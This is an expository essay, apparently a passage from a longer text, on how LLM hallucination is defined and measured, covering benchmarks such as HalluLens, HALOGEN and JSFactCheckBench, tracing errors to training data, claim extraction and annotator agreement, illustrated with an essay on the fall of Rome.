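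Drawing the line this way is useful partly because the texts used to train a model are a definite collection, whereas an outside authority on the truth can be difficult to define and is sometimes controversial. It also helps developers decide what to repair, because the two failures have different remedies. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure will invent less but have no more knowledge, whereas supplying newer documents corrects the Tokyo answer.

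Judging an essay against the training data is less useful to its reader, because a model can faithfully learn a falsehood from that data. For example, a vomitorium was a passage through which crowds left a Roman theatre, but according to a popular story it was a room where diners vomited to make space for more food. An essay that blames luxury for the fall of Rome might well include the story, and many web pages repeat it, so a model can reproduce it from its training text. Bang and colleagues do not count content as hallucinated if any part of the training data supports it. The story passes under that rule, and so does the correction, because other web pages debunk the story. Two essays that contradict each other on this point would therefore both be free of hallucination.

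Bang and colleagues would presumably call the story a failure of factuality. That position is consistent, but it means a model could have a hallucination rate of zero and still write false essays. Kalai and colleagues define extrinsic hallucination to include conflict with the world, so the story counts as one under their definition.

Oddly, the definition also counts some true answers as hallucinations. Suppose a model with no information about Kalai's birthday guesses a date in autumn and happens to be right. Bang and colleagues count a description of a non-existent Hong Kong bookstore as a hallucination because the shop is absent from the training data. By the same reasoning, the correct guess is also a hallucination, because nothing in the model's training data supports it.

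In practice the two standards are closer than the definitions suggest. The HalluLens benchmark uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data, which differ between models and are seldom disclosed, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. One of its three tests uses short questions with answers in Wikipedia, another calls for longer texts on such topics, and the third covers things that do not exist, where the right response is to decline. If an essay gives 467 for the deposition of the last emperor, a HalluLens checker and an ordinary fact checker would both consult Wikipedia and mark the date wrong. A HalluLens checker would find no support there for a true detail from a specialist book, even if the model had trained on the book. The paper's explanation of the Cape Town example is that the Games were never held there, which is a fact about the world, not about training data.

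### Whether retrieval restores a source

Web search undermines the third premise, because some of the content may come from the retrieved pages. These are short enough to read, so a checker can compare each sentence of the essay with them and test the sentences they cover for faithfulness. Retrieval can also correct out-of-date knowledge. In an example from Liu and Roth, the answer from a model's weights is that Andy Jassy heads Amazon Web Services, while a retrieved page lists Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024.

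It is less clear whether the essay should follow these pages, since the user didn't choose them and may never look at them. If one of them contains the vomitorium story, an essay that repeats it will match its source but be wrong about Rome. If a quarter of unambiguous factual questions bring up conflicting pages, a question about causes that historians dispute will probably do so more often. An essay that draws on pages from both sides of the dispute has to depart from some of them.

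The weights still affect the output after retrieval. Liu and Roth cite work showing that models often favor retrieved evidence that agrees with what they have already learned, even when other evidence contradicts it. A retrieval-based essay can therefore draw on both the pages and training, and a checker who looks only for agreement with the pages will treat a true addition from the weights as an error. So the objection works for a request such as "Tell me what these pages say about the fall of Rome", which is close to summarization, but for the original prompt it is better to treat the pages as evidence that the essay may use and a checker may question.

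### Tracing errors to the training data

The other objection is that researchers can sometimes trace an output to the training text it came from. If they could do this reliably, training data might serve as a source after all.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) built *HALOGEN*, a benchmark of 10,923 prompts for nine tasks, and collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and the first OLMo. Some tasks supply a text to summarize or simplify. Others are open or nearly so, such as "Tell me a bio of" followed by a person's name, or a request for a program that solves a given problem. In several tasks the right response is to decline, as when the prompt asks about a meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. The benchmark excludes opinion and creative writing.

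For each task, a program or a language model splits the response into small units and compares each with one reference chosen in advance. In programming answers, for example, the units are the names of the packages that the code imports, and the reference is the public index of Python packages. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that a different reference could lead to different verdicts. In GPT-4's responses, the share of unsupported units was 3% for summaries, 4% for package names, 13% for biographies and 86% for yes-or-no questions that require a justification. These figures are too old to describe current models, but the tracing that followed is still informative.

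Ravichander and colleagues took errors from the benchmark and looked for related text in large training collections. They sorted the errors into three types:

- *Type A*: the correct fact was in the training data.
- *Type B*: an incorrect fact was in the training data, or the model took a fact out of context.
- *Type C*: neither the correct fact nor an incorrect one was there, and the model over-generalized.

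The type of error varied with the task. Many of the invented package names were in the data, from 28 of 73 for OLMo (38%) to 21 of 29 for Llama-3-70B (72%), and these count as Type B errors. When a model got a senator's education wrong, the correct college was often in the data, which makes the error Type A. In a sample of 100 impossible-meeting errors from each of three models, the two names rarely occurred in the same document, so few of these errors were Type B.

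Type A errors occur even though the right answer was in the training text. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate (2026)* summarizes research that offers an explanation: a false continuation can become more probable than the true one when the correct fact is rare in the training text or expressed inconsistently there.

An error can be of both types. If the training data contains news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and claims on conspiracy sites that he was born in Kenya, a model that answers Kenya makes both types of error. The answer is not a hallucination under the HalluLens rule, because part of the training data supports it.

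The package results also show that training data can contain an invented package name without containing the false claim that such a package exists. Ravichander and colleagues examined documents that contained the invented names. Some names belonged to files inside a single project, some to packages that had since been withdrawn, and some to code in other programming languages. One, "your_module", was evidently a placeholder. A programmer who imports a private file called "container" isn't claiming that the public index has a package of that name.

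Another limit is that only one of the eight models in the package study, OLMo, came with published training data, so the searches for the others used public collections that might resemble theirs. The criteria also changed from task to task. For the meetings, Type B required only that both names occur in one document, while for the senators a sample of documents also had to entail the false claim. Finding a fact in the data also does not show that it caused the output, and Ravichander and colleagues leave questions of cause to future work.

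Of 100 unsupported statements examined in summaries by the better models, 83 came from misprocessing the document rather than from adding outside material. So even when retrieval puts the source in the prompt, the model may not follow it.

### Newer tracing methods

Liu, Blanton and colleagues built OLMoTrace to do such searches on the complete training data of three OLMo models while the user waits. It first finds the longest stretches of a response that occur word for word in the data. To make this fast, its developers sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so the best match for any passage is next to where the passage itself would go. The system then keeps the stretches made up of the least common words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by their overlap with the prompt and the whole response. The search took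 about 4.5 seconds for responses averaging 458 tokens.

In one example, an OLMo model writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace highlights the words and links to web pages that contain them, so the user can judge whether those pages are reliable. But it would highlight a false sentence in the same way if the model had copied it from a bad page. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

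Exact matching also misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets (2026)* tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. It did well on fragments of seven tokens. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share. *One Model, Many Morals (2025)* applied OLMoTrace to an OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found little copying. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. If essays are similar, a search would find stock phrases about Rome more often than the sentence that states why it fell.

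Other researchers look for training texts that affected the output, whatever their wording. *Influence functions* estimate how a model's prediction error on one text, $z'$, would change if training had left out another text, $z$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^*, z')^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^*, z).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error, $\theta^*$ is the weights after training, and each $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is a list of how the error on a text responds to a small change in each weight. If the two lists are similar, learning $z$ should also have improved the prediction of $z'$. The matrix $H$ adjusts for the curvature of the error around the final weights. It is too large to compute for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

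*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining (2024)* applied such a method to a model with 8 billion weights. Ordinary keyword search was better than the method at finding passages that state a fact, but those passages were often not the ones that affected the model's predictions. The two sets overlapped more as models improved.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the connection by retraining. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and examined 3,221 facts that each link two names, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Each pair of names occurred together at least ten times in the text. The model got 20.5% of the facts right under three different wordings. For each fact it had learned, they deleted every sentence containing both names, as well as sentences containing only one if that name was not very common. A second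 model trained on the remaining text was only 3.2 percentage points less accurate.

That difference is small because gains partly offset the losses. The first model got about 660 of the facts right. The second failed on 261 of these but got roughly 160 others right that the first had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, without Warsaw in the data, the model can answer Prague to the question about the Czech Republic. The second model still got about 400 of the original 660 facts right, although the sentences that most obviously state them had been deleted. The filter probably missed some statements, for instance those with unusual spellings, and a model can sometimes pick the right answer because it is a common one.

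For the 261 facts that the deletion did remove, they computed which sentences had most influenced the first model. Only 19% of the top-ten sentences mentioned both names, and 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The experiment used small models and a single training run for each dataset, so the percentages may not hold for large models. But it casts doubt on the idea that a model takes each fact in an essay from a particular passage.

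Tracing is likely to be even harder for well-known events. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution (2026)* tested tracing methods on invented facts, so that a model could have learned them only from known documents, and found that the methods performed worse when there were redundant statements and distracting documents. A real training collection probably gives the date of the last emperor's deposition thousands of times.

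Training data can still help predict errors. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection (2025)* counted how often a question's word sequences occur in a model's training data, and found that questions with more common wording were less likely, on average, to get hallucinated answers. This method uses the data as a statistical signal of risk, so it doesn't require any document to be right.

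### Models that train on their own false statements

Besides existing text, developers now also train models on text that the models write themselves. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes a chain of reasoning and a final answer, and the training program rewards it if the answer is correct. The reward makes everything in that response more probable, including any false statement in the reasoning.

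Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, examined whether such statements stay in the weights. In their illustration, a model correctly names Mount Everest after considering that Everest is in Arizona. They trained six open Qwen and Olmo models on 3,609 questions about stories and, separately, on 3,609 trivia questions. They used GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, to extract one false statement per question from responses with correct final answers. They then turned each statement into a multiple-choice question whose options included the falsehood and three other plausible answers, and recorded at successive stages of training whether the model chose the falsehood.

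If $h$ is the false statement, $p(h)$ the step at which the model wrote it, $T$ the last step and $a(M_j, h)$ equal to 1 when the model at step $j$ chooses the falsehood and 0 otherwise, the memorization score is

$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T - p(h)} \sum_{j=p(h)+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) \; - \; a(M_{p(h)}, h),$$

the average recall after the statement minus the recall just before training reinforced it. In practice they estimated it from eight saved versions of each model and the starting one.

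Recall of the reinforced falsehoods rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for unrewarded falsehoods that the same models produced on questions outside the training set. The effect appeared in all six models and lasted through a second round of training. It was generally stronger for harder questions, possibly because the training method gives a correct answer a larger reward when few attempts succeed. After training had reinforced the falsehood, the models were on average 7.23 points less likely to choose "None of the above" when it replaced one of the wrong options.

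In the trivia experiment, retracting a falsehood made almost no difference to the score. Falsehoods that the model had retracted in its own reasoning scored within 0.18 points of those it had not.

An increase of about five points is modest, and choosing a falsehood from four options isn't the same as writing it in an essay, as Atmakuru and Goyal point out. They also measured the probability that the models assign to the false statements when no options are given, which also rose sharply after the reinforcing step. The labels are a weaker part of the evidence, since one language model both found the statements and judged them false.

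The result creates a problem for any definition that judges statements against the training data. If that data includes what the model wrote during training, a statement can be a hallucination when the model first produces it and be supported by the data from the next step on. Bang and colleagues sometimes refer specifically to the pre-training data, which would exclude the model's own writing but would also leave true facts that developers add in later training without support. The retracted statements fit neither reading, because the model learned to place Everest in Arizona from text that also states that Everest is not there.

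## Which parts of an essay can be true or false

Before comparing an essay with web pages, training data or the world, a checker has to decide what the essay claims. Some sentences make several claims at once, and some make none that evidence could settle. Suppose a model answers the question about the fall of Rome with this paragraph:

> In 467 the general Odoacer deposed Romulus Augustulus, the last emperor in the West, and became king of Italy. The empire fell because it had lost the African provinces and could no longer pay its army. It was a shameful end for the state that Augustus had founded. Plague may also have thinned the army's ranks. By then the empire was a hollow tree, waiting for a storm. Many historians now say that Roman society was transformed rather than destroyed.

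### Six sentences about Rome

A sentence is *truth-evaluable* if it states something that is either true or false, even if nobody can find out which. "Dulce used to sing to the young Afonso at night" is truth-evaluable, although probably no chronicle records whether she did.

The sentence with the date can be true or false, and it is false because the year was 476. Splitting it into separate claims shows that the mistake is in the date, since Odoacer did depose Romulus and did become king. But the year applies to both events, so if the splitter attaches it to each, one mistake produces two false claims.

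The causal sentence is also true or false, at least in principle, though historians disagree about which. A careless split gives "The empire lost the African provinces", "The empire could no longer pay its army" and "The empire fell". A checker could find support for all three in a textbook, but the split drops the word "because", and with it the sentence's main claim. An essay that named the wrong cause would pass this check as long as the supposed cause and the fall both happened.

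Historical records can't show that the end was shameful, because that is a value judgement. Philosophers disagree about whether value judgements can be true or false, and fact checkers usually set them aside as opinion. The sentence also presupposes that Augustus founded the state, which a checker can look up. Splitting the sentence into separate claims makes this one available to check, but also gives it the same weight as the others, even though the sentence mentioned it only in passing.

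The hedged sentence means only that plague is a possible cause, and evidence against that is hard to imagine. If the splitter drops "may", the checker will test a stronger claim than the essay made. If the splitter keeps it, the claim will almost certainly pass, so a model could improve its score by hedging everything.

The metaphor is probably meant to say that the empire looked strong but could not have survived a shock. Historians could argue about that claim, while the literal reading is plainly false. Splitting the sentence into separate claims gives "The empire was hollow", which loses the contrast between appearance and strength. A checker has to either choose a paraphrase to check or leave the sentence out.

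The last sentence is true if many historians do say this, even if they are wrong about Rome. Without the attribution it becomes "Roman society was transformed rather than destroyed", which takes a side in a dispute that the essay only reported.

### How claim extraction works

Most automatic checkers have a language model turn the text into a list of claims. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, describe a procedure with five steps, which here are applied to the Roman paragraph:

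1. Split each sentence into atomic claims. The first sentence gives the deposition, Romulus's place as last emperor, and Odoacer's kingship.
2. Resolve pronouns and incomplete names. "It had lost the African provinces" becomes "The Western Roman Empire had lost the African provinces".
3. Restore omitted times, causes and comparisons. "Odoacer became king of Italy" gets its year back, and the loss of Africa becomes a cause of the fall again.
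4. Add context such as presuppositions, for example that Augustus founded the state.
5. Check that each claim is concrete and objectively verifiable, and revise it if necessary.

Some systems discard the claims that fail the last step. VeriScore, a method for scoring long answers, extracts only verifiable claims, according to *ElementCheck* (2026). *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), which extracts claims from reviews of scientific papers, also removes speculative statements, so its filter might delete the sentence about plague. The step is not reliable, because Niwa and colleagues' annotators still found 9.1% of the extracted claims impossible to evaluate.

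Splitting, the first step, removes context that the third step has to restore. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often that context stays missing, using 451 claims that SAFE, an earlier checking system, had extracted from two models' answers to real users' requests. Four annotators judged 12.68% of the claims incomplete. About half of these lacked a condition, and 38% referred to something ambiguously. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared, but the extracted claim left out the condition.

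Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this affects the verdicts. They had people repair incomplete claims in a second set of answers, chosen because such problems were common in it, and ran the same automatic checker before and after the repairs. The verdict changed for 24.9% of the repaired claims. The checker rated far fewer claims as supported and more as contradicted after the repairs, so the incomplete versions had made the models look more accurate than they were.

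Extraction can also be accurate. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors checked 410 claims extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misrepresented its answer, and 13 were hard to understand on their own. Those answers were biographies and texts on science and geography, which tend to state one fact after another. An essay that argues for an explanation has more conditions and causes that extraction can omit, so the higher error rate is probably the better estimate for such essays.

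### The unsupported share

The usual score for a text is

$$\text{unsupported share} = \frac{\text{number of unsupported claims}}{\text{number of all claims}}.$$

Many papers instead report the share of claims that are supported, which is 1 minus this number, and call it *factual precision*. FActScore, a 2023 method developed on biographies, made this measure popular.

The score depends on how finely the extractor splits the text. Suppose an answer about Odoacer has four sentences and its only error is the year 467. An extractor that keeps each sentence whole produces four claims, three of them true, while one that splits each sentence in two produces eight claims, seven of them true.

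| Four claims | Eight claims |
| --- | --- |
| Romulus was a boy when his father, Orestes, made him emperor. | Romulus was a boy when he became emperor. <br> Orestes, his father, made him emperor. |
| **Odoacer deposed Romulus in 467.** | Odoacer deposed Romulus. <br> **The deposition happened in 467.** |
| Odoacer became king and ruled Italy from Ravenna. | Odoacer became king. <br> Odoacer ruled Italy from Ravenna. |
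| Theodoric besieged Odoacer in Ravenna and killed him in 493. | Theodoric besieged Odoacer in Ravenna. <br> Theodoric killed Odoacer in 493. |

The unsupported share is 1/4, or 25%, for the first extractor and 1/8, or 12.5%, for the second. A study that labels whole answers, as Ren and colleagues did with chatbot replies, would label this one hallucinated, just as it would an answer with every fact wrong. The unsupported share also depends on the answer's length. If the model added eight true but trivial claims, the second extractor's figure would fall from 12.5% to 6.25%, even though the year would still be wrong.

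Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) show in *TriQua* how existing systems differ on a short text that places France in Europe and gives its 2026 population as 64.5 million, excluding the overseas departments. VeriScore splits the text into two claims, and RefChecker splits it into four. If only the year were wrong, the share of unsupported claims would be 50% for VeriScore and could be 25% for RefChecker. TriQua treats the population as a base statement and attaches the year and the exclusion to it as qualifiers. It counts each part separately, so a wrong year makes only one unit wrong, and the checker still has the whole context.

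Restored context can also inflate the total. TriQua may extract two facts that both mention the club from a sentence saying that Ronaldo won two trophies while playing for Corinthians. The sentence has three pieces of information, but a simple count gives four because it counts the club twice, so TriQua merges the repeats.

The choice of system made less difference when Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared each system's scores for 157 biographies with scores based on human labels. With their main model, the average gap was 8.2 percentage points for TriQua, 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. But the human-based scores also relied on one particular way of splitting the biographies, so they were not a neutral standard.

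Sentences that are neither true nor false can also change the share of claims counted as unsupported. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts claims into supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual, and counts the last three as unsupported. If the answer about Odoacer also called the empire's end shameful and compared the empire to a hollow tree, this scheme would probably label both statements unverifiable. The unsupported share would then be 3/10, or 30%. If the extractor discarded opinions and metaphors, the share would stay at 12.5%.

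Extraction can hide an error. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a model may alter a claim while splitting the text, for instance by correcting a wrong birth date. The checker then confirms the corrected claim and misses the error in the original answer.

### True claims that mislead

An essay might say: "The emperor Valentinian III killed his general Aetius. The Huns invaded Italy." Both sentences are true, but together they suggest that the murder left Italy undefended. In fact the Huns invaded in 452 and Aetius died in 454.

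Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built 1,303 test cases of this kind from summaries of books and television episodes. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, list the events of each summary, then shuffled the list and had the model write a new text in that order. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, and later they break up and Amy goes out with John. The reordered version has Amy go out with John first, so she seems to have provoked Mike's violence.

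They tested whether existing methods scored the accurate summaries higher than the reordered ones. The methods were rated on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. FActScore, which checks one claim at a time, got 50.45. The best result was 64.23, from GPT-4o-mini judging each text as a whole. Stronger models may do better at judging whole texts, but a list of claims without their order lacks the information needed to find the error.

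This weakness comes partly from how claims are extracted. An extractor that included when events happened would produce the claim that Amy went out with John before Mike became violent, which a checker could mark false. Zheng and colleagues also propose a method that checks both individual facts and the order of events, and it beat the other claim-by-claim methods by more than eight points.

Omissions are harder to deal with because the extractor can't extract information that isn't there. An essay could accurately describe the deposition of the last western emperor but never mention that the eastern half of the empire lasted almost another thousand years, and a reader might conclude that Roman rule had ended everywhere. *Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally omits important details. It gives the example of a statement that electronic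 gadgets were mandatory for India's electronic census, which leaves out that the government would provide them. An essay from a language model can unintentionally mislead through the same kind of omission.

Automatic judges also have trouble detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight ways of using language models to judge clinical notes. They scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, where random guessing would score 0.5. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) reports that general-purpose models also often missed misleading omissions in news previews.

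One remedy is to list in advance what a good answer should contain and measure *recall*, the share of the list that the answer covers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues took such lists from well-rated answers on Reddit and from the verified claims of four language models. One question was why English was not the official language of the United States. A model's answer was that the country had no official language at the federal level, with no explanation of why. This answer had 100% precision but only 34% recall.

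This works for questions that have a fairly definite answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues excluded questions with many legitimate answers, such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo. For the essay on Rome, a list drawn from historians who blame invasion would penalize an essay that blames civil war, even if everything in the essay were true.

### Whether people agree on what to check

In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) tested whether two people agree on which sentences count. Their benchmark asks language models for 200-word paragraphs on 2,500 topics in five fields. For the human study, they chose ten topics per field and drew up to ten extracted claims per topic from each of two models, GPT-4o-mini and Sonar, for a total of 958 claims.

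Each field had two annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in it. They first judged whether a claim was scientifically worth checking. If it was, they judged whether a survey article or encyclopedia entry on the topic and web search excerpts supported it. The second comparison includes only the 654 claims that both annotators considered worth checking.

| Field | Claims | Worth checking: kappa | Worth checking: raw agreement | Supported: kappa | Supported: raw agreement |
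| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | 200 | 0.31 | 69% | 0.39 | 72% |
| Life sciences | 199 | 0.36 | 84% | 0.57 | 85% |
| Physical sciences and mathematics | 191 | 0.43 | 86% | 0.28 | 61% |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 187 | 0.24 | 72% | 0.19 | 69% |
| Arts and humanities | 181 | 0.17 | 76% | 0.06 | 73% |
| All | 958 | 0.29 | 77% | 0.30 | 72% |

These disagreements would affect the share of claims counted as unsupported, because the calculation would include quite different sets of claims depending on which annotator's judgement was used. In engineering, the two annotators agreed that 102 claims should be checked and that 36 should not, but they disagreed about the other 62.

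The kappa of 0.06 for arts and humanities understates how often the annotators agreed. They gave the same verdict on 73% of the claims, but kappa is low when one label dominates. For instance, they agreed on all 14 claims about the philosopher Frantz Fanon, but the paper lists a kappa of 0 for that topic because both annotators gave every claim the same label. Each field also had only one pair of annotators, so the difficulty of a field can't be separated from the habits of those two people. The topics in arts and humanities came from an encyclopedia of philosophy, so the result may not apply to history essays.

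One disputed claim was that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" antibacterial coatings, with no comparison given. Another was that climate-induced migration can create fertile ground for conflict, which one annotator found too vague while the other took "conflict" to mean any social tension. A third was that Cynosarges, a gymnasium, contributed to the athletic landscape of ancient Athens. One annotator considered this a historical fact, and the other doubted that it was a scientific matter. That last disagreement comes from the word "scientifically" in the instructions, so the kappa of 0.29 measures more than disagreement about which sentences can be true or false.

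Agreement can be much higher on a narrower task. In Peerify, two annotators with detailed guidelines judged how well evidence supported 300 claims from reviews of scientific papers, and their kappa was about 0.96. But separating facts from opinions did not make the facts easy to judge. A model sorted the full set of 800 claims into 444 objective and 356 subjective ones. When two language models labelled how well each claim was supported, a human had to settle their disagreements on 41.4% of the objective claims and 38.2% of the subjective ones.

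### When models decide what is checkable

A language model usually makes the decision in the fifth extraction step. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested a related ability on the separate conditions in rules for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions. A condition is *decidable* if a fixed procedure can settle it from stated facts without interpretation. For example, "logs are retained for twenty-four months" is decidable, but "the disclosure is adequate" requires judgement.

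Four models, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, labelled 832 such items. Agreement between pairs of models, measured by kappa, was 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases. It fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, a US financial regulator. GPT-4o called 41 of these conditions decidable, while Llama called 145 of them decidable. On 73 rules for a credit agent, GPT-4o called more decidable than Llama did, 62 against 48.

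Rhodes argues that the models did not disagree simply because the legal conditions are ambiguous. If ambiguity were the cause, people would disagree too, but the models should hedge, none should lean consistently one way, and their labels should stay the same when the wording changes. Instead, the models gave confident and opposite answers, and two of them often contradicted themselves when a neutral template reworded the condition. Opus changed its label on 33% of contested conditions and 5% of clear ones, and GPT-4o on 44% and 7%.

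Only part of this reply is convincing. The instructions forbade hedging, so the lack of hedging shows little. Nearly all the legal conditions that GPT-4o called decidable were also on Llama's list, as expected if both models applied the same vague standard and GPT-4o applied it more strictly. This does not explain as easily why GPT-4o was the more lenient model on the credit agent's rules. The rewording results are good evidence against Opus and GPT-4o, but Sonnet's labels were almost as stable on contested conditions as on clear ones, and Llama changed its labels more often on the clear ones.

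When Rhodes gave the models more detailed instructions with worked examples, the share of contested conditions fell from 65% to 34% for the EU AI Act, which suggests that vague instructions had caused much of the disagreement. But across the legal texts, the models were right on only 57.7% of the 71 conditions on which they newly agreed. Labeling all 71 as decidable would have scored 74.6%. The labels counted as correct came from another language model, so both figures depend on how that model separated decidable conditions from the rest.

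He concedes that some conditions are "genuinely grey" and have no correct label, but he sees this as another reason not to rely on a single model's confident answer. In a smaller test, a person labeled 53 FINRA rules, and the models again agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.34 to 0.48. Because only one person labeled the rules, the test cannot show whether people would agree with one another, which was the point of the objection.

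Rules for agents are also different from claims in essays, and the four models are no longer recent. But extracting claims from the Roman paragraph involves a similar choice. Most models would probably keep the deposition of Romulus as a checkable claim. The extraction model and the wording of its instructions may affect whether the plague and the historians' opinion count towards the score.

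## What a claim is judged against, and when it cannot be verified

Once a checker has a list of claims, it can compare each one with a reference to see whether the reference supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. This doesn't establish whether the claim is true, which is what readers usually want to know. A web page that gives 467 as the year Odoacer deposed Romulus Augustulus supports the false date in the Roman essay. If the baseball player Shohei Ohtani was born at 21:03, a sentence giving that time is true even if no page the checker can find mentions it.

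A claim can be true even if no one has verified it, but whether it counts as supported depends on who searched, when, and in which sources. Papers often blur the distinction between truth and support. When Niwa and colleagues tested language models as fact-checkers, they defined "Supported" to mean that a statement was correct if the model had no evidence, but that the evidence showed the statement was correct if the model had some. Ravichander and colleagues count a unit as hallucinated if their reference does not support it, though they acknowledge that naming one "source of truth" for each task is a convention.

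Checkers have no direct access to the truth, so they have to rely on whether sources support a claim. This support is good evidence that the claim is true if the sources are reliable, up to date and in agreement, and if the claim is precise enough to compare with them.

### The construction of JSFactCheckBench

Niwa and colleagues built JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark from October 2026, to record the conditions behind each verdict. They compared it with 14 earlier datasets and found that none recorded the date for which its human labels hold.

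Niwa and colleagues drew 85 questions at random from a collection of 385 based on misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. One was whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. Two models, chosen at random from eleven, answered each question, giving 170 answers. A small Llama model split these into claims using the five-step procedure that the Roman paragraph illustrated. Removing duplicates and garbled claims left 1,913, or about 11 per answer.

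Three professional annotators read the question, the full answer and up to ten web pages for each claim, and chose one of four labels:

- *Supported*: the evidence shows that the claim is correct.
- *Refuted*: the evidence shows that it is incorrect.
- *Not enough information*: the claim states a fact, but the pages do not settle it.
- *Unevaluable*: nobody could verify the claim even in principle, for example because it is an opinion.

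They also recorded how much each claim matters to the question. "Calling an ambulance is generally free of charge" is a *main* claim because it answers the question. "Medical treatment at the receiving hospital may incur a fee" is *supplementary*, and "Fire engines in Japan are red" is *irrelevant*.

| Type of claim | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | Unevaluable | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
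| Main | 250 | 70 | 140 | 23 | 483 |
| Supplementary | 625 | 172 | 345 | 108 | 1,250 |
| Irrelevant | 54 | 8 | 74 | 44 | 180 |
| All claims | 929 | 250 | 559 | 175 | 1,913 |
| Share of all claims | 48.6% | 13.1% | 29.2% | 9.1% | 100% |

There was enough evidence to judge 1,179 of the claims, and 21% of those were wrong. This figure is a poor guide to current models in ordinary use, because the questions were drawn from misinformation and the answers came from models released in 2023 and 2024.

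The shares also depend on how Niwa and colleagues combined the three annotators' labels. If only one annotator found evidence for or against a claim, they used that annotator's label. If annotators disagreed about whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim, they used the majority label. They kept "unevaluable" only if all three had chosen it. For the roughly 2% of claims that these rules did not settle, two more annotators discussed the case and chose a label.

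To test the labels, two additional annotators judged 50 of the claims again. All the labels, including the original ones, matched for 94% of these claims. But the additional annotators received the passage that the first group had relied on, so the agreement shows that people read a given passage in the same way, without testing whether they would find the same passage themselves.

The annotation took 294 hours and cost about $14,600, which is about $7.50 per claim or roughly $85 for an average answer. At that rate, checking an essay with 50 claims would cost $375, which is why most studies use automatic checkers for large collections of text.

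### The date of the verdict

The answers to 39 of the 85 questions (46%) can change. For 21 of them, such as whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app, the answer could change within a year. For the other 18, such as those about laws and official standards, a change would probably take longer. The remaining 46 questions, such as whether drinking baking soda cures cancer, have stable answers.

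Niwa and colleagues therefore attach a *reference time* to each claim. This is the date they collected the evidence, unless the claim itself specifies a time. In their published examples, it is 15 February 2026. Without a reference time, a label holds for the day the annotator searched, and the system being tested has no access to that date.

Fixing the date makes the verdict definite, but the choice of date affects what the verdict measures. The answers came from models of 2023 and 2024, so some of the refuted claims may have been true when the models were trained. A user who reads such a claim in February 2026 is still misinformed, but a developer would want to separate outdated knowledge from invention, as Bang and colleagues do with the answer that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo.

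The labels will also become outdated. Niwa and colleagues warn that for matters such as statistics and company policies, the benchmark may stop matching current facts unless someone updates both the evidence and the labels.

### The sources that count as evidence

The annotators could use only pages from a list of 1,397 website domains, which Niwa and colleagues fixed before they searched. They included a domain only if some outside institution had vetted it:

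- Japan's domain registry checks organizations before it issues the addresses reserved for government bodies, universities, companies and incorporated associations.
- The national association of newspaper publishers and editors binds its members to editorial standards.
- The Tokyo Stock Exchange has rules for what listed companies may say about their own products and business.
- Wikipedia's editors had cited the remaining domains at least twice on Japanese pages about politics, incidents, disasters or elections.

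Some other datasets instead ban known unreliable sites, but this still lets in any unreliable site that nobody has listed yet. Niwa and colleagues also excluded two fact-checking sites because a system could copy the verdict from them. This is sensible for a test, though someone checking a real essay would probably want to read those sites first.

A page on an approved domain can still be wrong, and the list treats all pages on a site alike. Companies' own sites count as evidence, including for claims about their products. Annotators relied on 667 pages, of which 172 had the address type reserved for companies and 205 had the one reserved for the national government.

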